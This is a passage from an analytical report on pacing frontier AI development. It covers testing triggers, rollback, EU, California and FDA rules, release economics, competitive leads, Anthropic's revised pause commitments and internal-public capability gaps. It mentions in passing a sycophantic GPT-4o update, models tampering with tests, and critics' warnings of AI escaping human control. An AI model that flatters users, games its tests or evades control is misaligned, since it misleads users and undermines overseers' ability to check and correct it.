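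| Full tests after 4-fold growth since the last fully tested version | Triggered after about 70 weeks | Triggered after 15 weeks |
| Full tests every six months | Growth of 1.7-fold between tests | Growth of 12-fold between tests |
| At most 2-fold growth in any six months | No effect | Developer must stop after seven updates |

A fixed baseline needs upkeep. The developer has to keep the old model working and test it with current tools and prompts, because otherwise better tools will look like a better model. The baseline also has to move eventually, or every new version will exceed the limit. It should move only after full tests, since a developer that could change the baseline whenever it liked would be back to comparing each version with the last.

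Comparing each update only with the original model can miss a recent loss. Suppose a model has become much better at refusing dangerous requests over ten updates, and the eleventh undoes half of that progress. The new version still looks better than the original, and only a comparison with the tenth update shows the loss. Testers therefore need to compare each update with both the original model and the previous update.

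A budget for growth over a period limits the rate of progress, so a regulator that wants small steps would also need to cap each update. If the budget renews on fixed dates, such as 1 January and 1 July, a developer could double effective compute in late June and again in early July, a 4-fold rise within days. A rule that covers any six consecutive months prevents this.

Calendar triggers, such as Anthropic's former six-month rule for post-training improvements, don't require anyone to measure growth. They can also cover new tools and memory, which effective compute leaves out. But as the table shows, the amount of change they allow between tests varies widely. A rule that requires full tests after 4-fold growth or six months, whichever comes first, would catch both fast growth and changes that are hard to measure.

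Full tests are slow, however. If they take a month and the developer keeps updating the model weekly, the tested version is four updates old when the results arrive. If each update adds 10% to effective compute, the current version has almost 1.5 times as much as the tested one. The developer can pause updates during the tests, or rely on quicker automatic tests to check the updates made in the meantime.

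A developer could run those automatic tests on every update and restore the previous version if a score gets worse. Of these remedies, only this one is fast enough for true continual learning, but it produces many false alarms. If a developer runs 100 independent tests on each update, and each test has a 1% chance of failing by accident, each update has a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The developer can make the tests less sensitive, but the tests will then miss more small declines.

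Automatic rollback also works only for faults that somebody has thought to measure. A system based on users' ratings would probably have kept the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because the people who tried it liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because its staff looked at the model's behavior and decided it was wrong.

Restoring the old weights may not fully restore the old behaviour, because any notes the faulty version saved to memory can influence the restored one. If the model learns continually, a rollback also erases anything useful it has learned since the developer saved the old version. The developer will be reluctant to go back very far, which is a problem if the fault built up slowly.

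### When the law sees a new model

The European Union takes the broadest view of what counts as one model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this approach because techniques such as merging weights make it hard to say where one model stops and another starts.

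Under this definition, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model as Kimi K3, even though post-training made it far better at hacking. A limit on how much more capable each new model is than the last would then be useless, since the developer could keep improving one "model" for years.

The definition makes more sense for the duties that the EU actually imposes. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks continuously throughout the model's life cycle. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Developers must also keep counting compute after release. If later training takes a model over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

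The rules are different when another company modifies the model. That company normally counts as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵. A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for its modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the Commission kept the one-third threshold but made explicit that it never applies to the original developer.

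The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet this test. Like other compute limits, the test would also miss a dangerous ability added by fine-tuning that uses little compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Tools and new uses fall under another part of the AI Act, which covers complete AI systems rather than the models inside them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that a system can become high-risk without a new model, for instance when someone starts using it for a purpose the law treats as high-risk. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from December 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will cover systems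 already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterward. This gives companies a reason to make many small changes and argue that none was significant.

California SB 53 (2025) requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. They could use a 4-fold rise in effective compute, a benchmark score or their own judgment, and the law doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with. Anthropic's own proposals would similarly have developers update their published test reports when they "substantially modify" a model.

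California's law is more precise about compute. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a model starts at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update adds 10²⁴, the eleventh update takes it above the threshold. This properly accounts for small updates that add up, but only in determining whether the law covers a model. Once it does, the developer decides which updates need a new report.

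The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules for repeated updates. A manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

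- a description of each planned change, including how often updates will happen and whether software will make them automatically
- the method for developing, testing and introducing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

Manufacturers should test each new version against both the original and the most recent version. If a change fails and they can't resolve the failure, they record the failure and don't introduce the change. The FDA will also consider plans for software that learns continuously, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. The current version of the guidance, issued in August 2025, has the same three-part structure.

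The FDA also controls when an updated device can become the baseline for new ones. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A long series of updates under a plan therefore can't lower the standard for new devices.

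The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan risks having the product seized. A step limit for frontier models could use the same double comparison, pass marks and rule about baselines. The list of planned changes would be much harder to copy. The FDA wants a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device has to keep its intended use. A program that detects skin cancer has one task, so its maker can say in advance what a better version would do. A developer about to give a general-purpose model more reinforcement learning often can't say which new abilities will result.

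## Commercial reasons for large leaps and for frequent small releases

Developers could change their models every week. They have some commercial reasons to sell each improvement as soon as it works, and others to save improvements for one big launch.

### Reasons for large steps

A clear lead over competitors attracts customers, investors and attention, and a slight improvement rarely produces one. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

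Fixed costs also favour fewer, larger releases. Each release needs training, a safety review and a launch, and much of that costs the same whether the new model is slightly or greatly better. But an improvement earns nothing while it waits. If a company releases a model every T months, each improvement waits T/2 months on average. Let F be the fixed cost of a release, and v the monthly revenue that each month's improvements add once customers have them. Then

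cost per month = F/T + v × T/2

best interval = √(2F/v)

With invented figures of $200 million for the fixed cost F and $25 million for v, the best interval between releases is four months. If F falls to $50 million, the best interval is two months. A more expensive safety review raises F, which gives the company a reason to release less often or to look for a cheaper review.

New hardware arrives in large blocks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Developers also pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that one of Anthropic's equipment leases costs about $125.2 billion over five years, or $2.1 billion a month. These commitments give a company a strong reason to start a much larger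 training run as soon as a site opens, but it could also use the chips for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Secrecy is another reason to wait, because a release shows rivals that a new method works. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Just over four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which scored four points higher on the ECI. A developer that keeps a method secret for longer can improve it several times before anyone copies it.

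### Reasons for small steps

Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. Franzen reports that 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage, and that much of its revenue came without long-term commitments. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. If one of them moves its work to a better model, Anthropic loses the income almost at once, though improving its own model can bring in money just as fast.

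A company that waits six months between releases also risks spending most of that time behind its competitors. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Post-training an existing model is often far cheaper than pre-training a new one, about 100 times cheaper in Epoch AI's rough illustration for GPT-4.5. By the formula above, a company that repeats only the post-training should release about ten times as often. The real difference is smaller, because the costs of experiments, safety reviews and launches don't fall as much. Frequent releases also bring in customer feedback sooner, and the company doesn't have to promise a spectacular new generation.

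### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The table lists each model that beat its own developer's previous best on the ECI, using scores from Epoch AI. It leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions, which get extra computing power at run time. Each column runs from oldest to newest, and the brackets give the gain over the entry above and the number of days between the two.

| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
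| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023: 126.2 | Claude 2, 11 Jul 2023: 119.5 | PaLM 2, 17 May 2023: 114.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 Apr 2024: 127.6 (+1.4, 392 days) | Claude Instant, 9 Aug 2023: 121.1 (+1.6, 29 days) | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 13 Dec 2023: 116.9 (+2.2, 210 days) |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024: 128.8 (+1.2, 34 days) | Claude 3 Opus, 29 Feb 2024: 126.5 (+5.4, 204 days) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024: 127.2 (+10.2, 153 days) |
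| GPT-4o update, 6 Aug 2024: 129.1 (+0.3, 85 days) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024: 130.0 (+3.5, 112 days) | Gemini 1.5 Pro update, 24 Sep 2024: 132.7 (+5.5, 133 days) |
| o1-mini, 12 Sep 2024: 136.6 (+7.6, 37 days) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update, 22 Oct 2024: 134.3 (+4.3, 124 days) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 Dec 2024: 135.2 (+2.5, 78 days) |
| o1, 17 Dec 2024: 142.7 (+6.0, 96 days) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025: 141.8 (+7.5, 125 days) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 Jan 2025: 136.2 (+1.0, 41 days) |
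| o3, 16 Apr 2025: 147.1 (+4.4, 120 days) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025: 143.0 (+1.2, 87 days) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025: 144.6 (+8.4, 69 days) |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025: 150.0 (+2.9, 113 days) | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025: 144.4 (+1.4, 75 days) | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, 5 Jun 2025: 145.8 (+1.2, 66 days) |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025: 153.3 (+3.3, 126 days) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025: 146.9 (+2.5, 55 days) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025: 153.1 (+7.2, 166 days) |
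| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026: 156.2 (+2.9, 56 days) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025: 150.0 (+3.0, 56 days) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026: 154.6 (+1.6, 93 days) |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026: 156.5 (+0.3, 28 days) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026: 155.0 (+5.0, 73 days) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026: 157.1 (+2.5, 175 days) |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026: 158.7 (+2.2, 49 days) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026: 155.9 (+1.0, 70 days) | |
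| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026: 161.1 (+2.4, 77 days) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026: 157.7 (+1.8, 42 days) | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 (56 days) | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026: 162.5 (+4.8, 12 days) | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 (84 days) | |
| | Claude Fable 5.2, by 17 Nov 2026 | |

The scores stop in mid-August. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index.

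Releases have become more frequent and steps smaller:

| Year | New bests with scores | Median interval | Median step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 112 days | 4.3 points |
| 2025 | 12 | 81 days | 3.0 points |
| 2026, to 13 August | 10 | 63 days | 2.3 points |

Dividing each median step by its interval gives roughly 13 to 14 points a year in all three periods, so the companies made about the same yearly progress on this index in smaller, more frequent steps. Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier is similar, at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated the increase to April 2024 and put it at 90%.

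Individual steps are less certain than the medians. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5, so its gain of 2.2 points over GPT-5.4 could be mostly noise. The measured step to Gemini 1.5 Pro is too large because Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's best model of the previous generation, has no score.

Saving up improvements did not reliably produce a large gain. OpenAI gained 1.4 points after 392 days, and Google gained 2.5 after 175. Several of the largest gains came when a company adopted a new method. For example, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were their companies' first reasoning models in the table, and each gained more than seven points. A company can release more often, but it can't always split the gain from a new method into smaller steps.

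### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 8 points above the latest GPT-4o on the ECI, a large step between two models without special training in reasoning. But o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 5 points above GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster". That Claude model, the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 3 points below GPT-4.5 on the ECI. A company can therefore take a large step in general ability and still lose to a rival at the task its customers pay for.

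Expectations for GPT-5 were higher still. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the last, and Epoch AI says many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. It thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. The GPT-5 released in August 2025 broke the pattern, probably using less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI attributes this largely to a shortage of time. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments, data and time to apply the new post-training methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. Competition therefore seems to have led OpenAI to take a smaller step sooner. This explanation is Epoch AI's inference, not OpenAI's own account, but it fits the release dates well.

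Many people found GPT-5 underwhelming. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, describes a consensus among experienced testers that it was an incremental improvement. It was an incremental improvement over o3, with a gain of 2.9 points in less than four months, but a huge one over GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, which had been 36 times GPT-3's.

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, but customers had already received 20.9 of those points through earlier models, mainly o1 and o3. A company that releases often will struggle to impress customers with a new generation, because they already have most of the improvement. This weakens the case for saving a big number such as "GPT-5" for a special launch. It also means that disappointment with a launch is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

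### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic is the best case for an estimate because it has published its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, or $5.7 billion a month. A month's delay would cost much less than that, since customers would go on paying for the old models. What the company loses is growth. If the delay shifts all its later growth back by a month, then

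revenue lost over a year = monthly revenue a year from now − monthly revenue now

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue growth at 45%, or about 13% a month. If that continued for a year, delaying the next model by a month would cost $19 billion, about 12% of the year's revenue. If growth fell to 5% a month, the delay would cost $4.5 billion, or about 5%. Both figures assume that all growth depends on the next model, but some comes from new customers for existing models and from extra chips to serve them. If a third of growth depends on the next model, the delay would cost roughly $1.5 billion to $6.5 billion.

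Anthropic could afford a delay, since it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It would still have to pay its compute bill, nearly $10 billion for the quarter, but it could use most of the chips to serve customers or run experiments in the meantime.

Investors may punish slower growth much more heavily. Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a stock-market valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the third-quarter figures lowered its expected value by about 4%, which would be $60 billion to $80 billion. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* also reports that the slowdown was likely to limit the valuation. Investors were reacting to a whole disappointing quarter, so a one-month delay should cost less, especially if the company explains it. But Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors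 to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases, so some will count even a well-explained delay against the company.

A company can also lose its lead within a month. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances about 1.2 points a month. In mid-August, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which is less than three weeks of progress, although the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap.

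But the lead on a general index seems to matter less commercially than developers might fear. OpenAI had the top model on the ECI from mid-December 2025 to early June 2026. In roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to $47 billion in May, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit this growth to its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's growth slowed after it took the lead with Fable 5. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on how its models compared with rivals' in practical use. He says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, although all three scored higher on the index than Opus 4.6.

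A month spent making a model more reliable may therefore recover some of what the delay costs. A month spent looking for dangerous abilities is less likely to do so, because most customers would never notice the difference.

### Less time to test each release

Frequent small releases meet most commercial needs. Customers get improvements quickly, no rival stays ahead for long and investors see steady progress. But frequent releases leave safety testers less time for each model. From 16 April to 24 July 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, an average of one every 25 days. Under the policy it had until February, Anthropic aimed to finish a full safety assessment in about a month. If each of the five models had needed a full assessment, the assessments would have had to overlap.

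The dates don't show that Anthropic cut any test short, because a company can test several models at once. With enough testers, it could give every model a full month of testing and still release one every 25 days. Each model would reach customers a month later, but the company would release just as many. The estimates above are therefore also a rough cost for a permanent one-month wait before every release, since the whole schedule moves back by a month only once.

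Overlapping tests make it harder to use what testers learn from one model to fix the next. If testing takes 30 days and a new model is ready every 25, the next model is already finished when the results for the last one arrive. A fault the testers find may be in both models, in which case the company has to hold back both releases to fix it.

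## Whether one developer's small steps limit the steps the whole industry takes

A developer that tests and repairs each model before training the next controls only its own steps. The frontier depends on every developer:

frontier = capability of the best model anyone has built

frontier step = capability of the new best model − capability of the old best model

Suppose developer A's models improve from 100 to 110 and then 120 points on an agreed test, and developer B's then jump from 90 to 150. The industry's top score rises by 30 points, from 120 to 150, although A never moved by more than 10. B's own safety testers have to assess a model that scores 60 points higher than B's last one.

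Competition can also make the frontier smoother than any single company's models. If A is at 100 and B at 110, and they take turns with steps of 20, A reaches 120, B reaches 130 and A reaches 140. The frontier moves by 10 each time, but each team still faces a step of 20 in its own models. Something similar happened in late 2025, going by Epoch AI's capabilities index without the Pro versions:

| Release in 2025 | Step from the company's own best | Step from the frontier |
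|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 7.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 3.0 points | None |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December | 3.3 points | 0.2 points |

A developer's previous best model can't be better than the frontier, meaning the best model from any developer, so a release never moves the frontier by more than it moves the developer's own best. If every developer kept its own steps to 10 points on a capability scale, no single release could move the frontier by more than 10. That guarantee fails if even one developer ignores the limit. Measuring steps only from the frontier would still let a developer take a large step from its own previous best. With the frontier at 120 and a limit of 10, a developer whose best model scores 90 could release one that scores 130, and its testers would face a step of 40.

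### How long one developer can hold the frontier back

Small steps don't have to slow a developer down, but the tests and repairs between them often do. Suppose A is L months ahead of B, and B keeps advancing at A's old speed. If A slows to a share s of that speed, then

time until B catches up = L / (1 − s)

With a lead of three months, this gives:

| A's new speed | B catches up after | Normal progress A makes in that time | Delay to the frontier |
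|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 3 months | None | 3 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 3 months' worth | 3 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 12 months | 9 months' worth | 3 months |

On these assumptions, A can delay the frontier by at most the lead it started with, whether it uses up that lead quickly or slowly. Once the lead is gone, B decides how fast the frontier moves and how large its steps are.

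### How restraint can spread

The table assumes that B's speed doesn't depend on A, which is often wrong. Followers train their models on the outputs of better ones and copy the leader's methods. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months in August 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. By that estimate, China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its current speed without American progress.

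Smaller, more frequent public releases can speed rivals up by giving them newer models to copy. If a company releases a model every six months, the best one available to rivals is three months old on average. With monthly releases, it is about two weeks old. A developer that takes small steps in public may therefore lose some of its lead even if it doesn't slow down.

A follower may also tie its own limits to the leader's. If closed models improved more slowly, Moonshot's ceiling on its own models' hacking ability would rise more slowly too, as long as the company kept to it.

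Other developers also imitate safety policies, and governments then turn them into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that after Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, eleven companies adopted similar ones, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The practice of having a framework spread most easily, though, and none of the laws made a rival take smaller steps.

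Cheap safety methods should spread more easily than delays. A rival that learns how to stop its model tampering with tests gets a better product, whereas one that copies a three-month wait loses three months of growth. Customers may also demand the same reliability from every supplier once one offers it.

### How it can fail to spread

Customers, investors and staff can move to a faster company. Axios reports that the people who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* said no single company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

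But staff don't always leave for a faster company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. A company that slowed down might keep some researchers like Coxon but lose others who want to work on the most capable models.

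Looser safety commitments can spread among developers as easily as restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further.

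### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in version 3.0 of its policy, citing a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

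The fact that rivals would continue is not enough to support the argument. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each build six frontier models a year, and each model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds it and 3% if the careless one does. These risks add up to about 24% a year (6 × 1 + 6 × 3). If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 18%.

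The pause would make things worse only if the careless developer built more than eight models a year instead of six, or if its risk per model rose above 4%, for example because it no longer benefited from the careful developer's research. Either could happen, since new customers and investors could pay for more training runs, and rivals do use published safety methods. The conclusion in Anthropic's policy depends on these effects, but the policy doesn't estimate either one.

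The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

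The most important change is therefore to Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from looser safeguards and promises to raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Most of the time nobody knows what rivals are doing, and the new rule then favours continuing, whereas the old one favoured waiting.

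### The commitments in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. This is the July 2026 version, shortened:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
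| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

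"Highly capable" is a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. METR's October estimate, that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, comes close to the second condition. But the policy's baseline is the fastest extended period of progress without significant help from AI, so the two figures may not match.

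A company can use each month of lead only once, so reserving the first promise for such models helps Anthropic save its lead for late in the process. AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown is worth most then, when the risks are higher and more capable models can help with safety research. But Anthropic may have no lead left by that point. The appendix doesn't say how many months make a lead "significant", and the promise lapses as soon as the company believes the lead is gone.

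The second promise depends on evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

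Conditional promises can still help if developers would rather slow down together than race, because each then needs only to trust that the others will do the same. Such promises help much less if a company would race even after everyone else had slowed down, as in a true prisoner's dilemma. AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all sides could let companies slow down gradually, each responding to the others, though a single defector could restart the race.

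Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. If it goes ahead despite high industry-wide risk, partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and report what it did to seek regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and an outside trust must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder to use competition as a casual excuse, but they don't limit how much more capable Anthropic's next model can be.

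### The criticism

Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that could prompt governments to act, while a report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway would get much less attention. They think other companies may use the change as an excuse. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. But on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

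Other critics are harsher. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's charges include the dropped commitments to pause. The signatories range from the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, to Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

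"Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is not, since Anthropic published the new policy and explained what it had dropped and why. The statement also doesn't address the collective-action argument, because it leaves open whether Anthropic should stop even if its rivals continue. People who disagree as much as Tegmark and Verdon would struggle to agree on that.

Still, the criticism shows a real weakness in Anthropic's position. A company can justify almost any speed by claiming that careful developers must stay at the frontier, because each company can consider itself the careful one. Anthropic's best answer would be to slow down when it can. Its 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next pre-training run already go further than Appendix A requires of a company without a significant lead.

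### How much lead a developer needs

The lead that matters depends on who slows down together:

| Who slows down | Who could overtake them | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Another leading company | 7 weeks |
| All developers of closed models | Developers of open-weight models | 3 months |
| All American developers | Chinese developers | 4 to 8 months, or a year to catch up if American development halts |

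The first figure is the median lead on Epoch AI's index. The second comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them.

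Kimi is Chinese, so Raschka's three months is also a rough estimate of the American lead in released models. It is shorter than AI Futures Project's range, perhaps because China caught up somewhat after August or because American companies have stronger unreleased models.

A developer can't safely use all of its lead, because it doesn't know exactly what its rivals have and can't return to full speed overnight:

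lead needed = planned delay + rivals' hidden progress + time to return to full speed

Suppose a company goes from four models a year to eight, and each of the four extra models requires a two-week pause for tests and repairs, adding about two months of delay a year. If rivals' unreleased models may be two months ahead of their public ones, and restarting at full speed takes a month, the company needs a lead of about five months. It would also have to gain two months on its rivals every year to keep this schedule indefinitely.

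Five months is about three times the usual lead of one company over the next, but it is within the estimated American lead over China. A leading company can therefore delay briefly by itself without losing its lead, and Anthropic's six weeks is close to the longest delay a typical lead allows. Longer delays require the other American developers to slow down too.

Better security could extend all of these leads. AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from able to protect their models from a determined government, so a rival could steal a new model soon after its developer finishes it. A company that slows down while it improves its security may even have a longer lead over China once models become far more dangerous.

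## Steps taken inside companies and what outsiders can see

Regulators, the public and rival developers have to guess how capable a company's unreleased models are. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. Because of this gap, the steps between released models can look small when the steps between internal models are large, or the reverse.

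### Three internal generations and one release

Suppose that in January a company releases a model that scores 100 on an agreed test, then finishes a better one every two months. In September, it releases the model it finished in July.

| Month | Best internal model | Best released model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | None |
| March | 110 | 100 | 10 points |
| May | 120 | 100 | 20 points |
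| July | 130 | 100 | 30 points |
| September | 140 | 130 | 10 points |

The company's testers never face a step of more than 10 points, but the public faces one of 30. Outsiders couldn't tell from the released models alone whether the company took three steps or one. Even the release doesn't give the public the company's best model, because by September the company has a better one.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 19 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's description of a new model and its test results). *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Customers without special access got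 almost the same increase over three releases, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which gained 1.0, 1.8 and 4.8 points on Epoch AI's public index. A rule that limited each release to a gain of 5 points would have allowed all three.

This comparison is rough because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic measured in April, and scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. But Anthropic's staff probably got most of the increase in capability at once, and up to 15 weeks before ordinary customers did.

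### How far ahead internal models are

Developers rarely say when they finished a model, so the best evidence is the earliest date someone is known to have used or tested it. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already testing a model from the Astra family in July.

| Model | Earliest known use or test inside the company | Release | Delay |
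|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version, January 2026 | 5 February | 5 days to 5 weeks |
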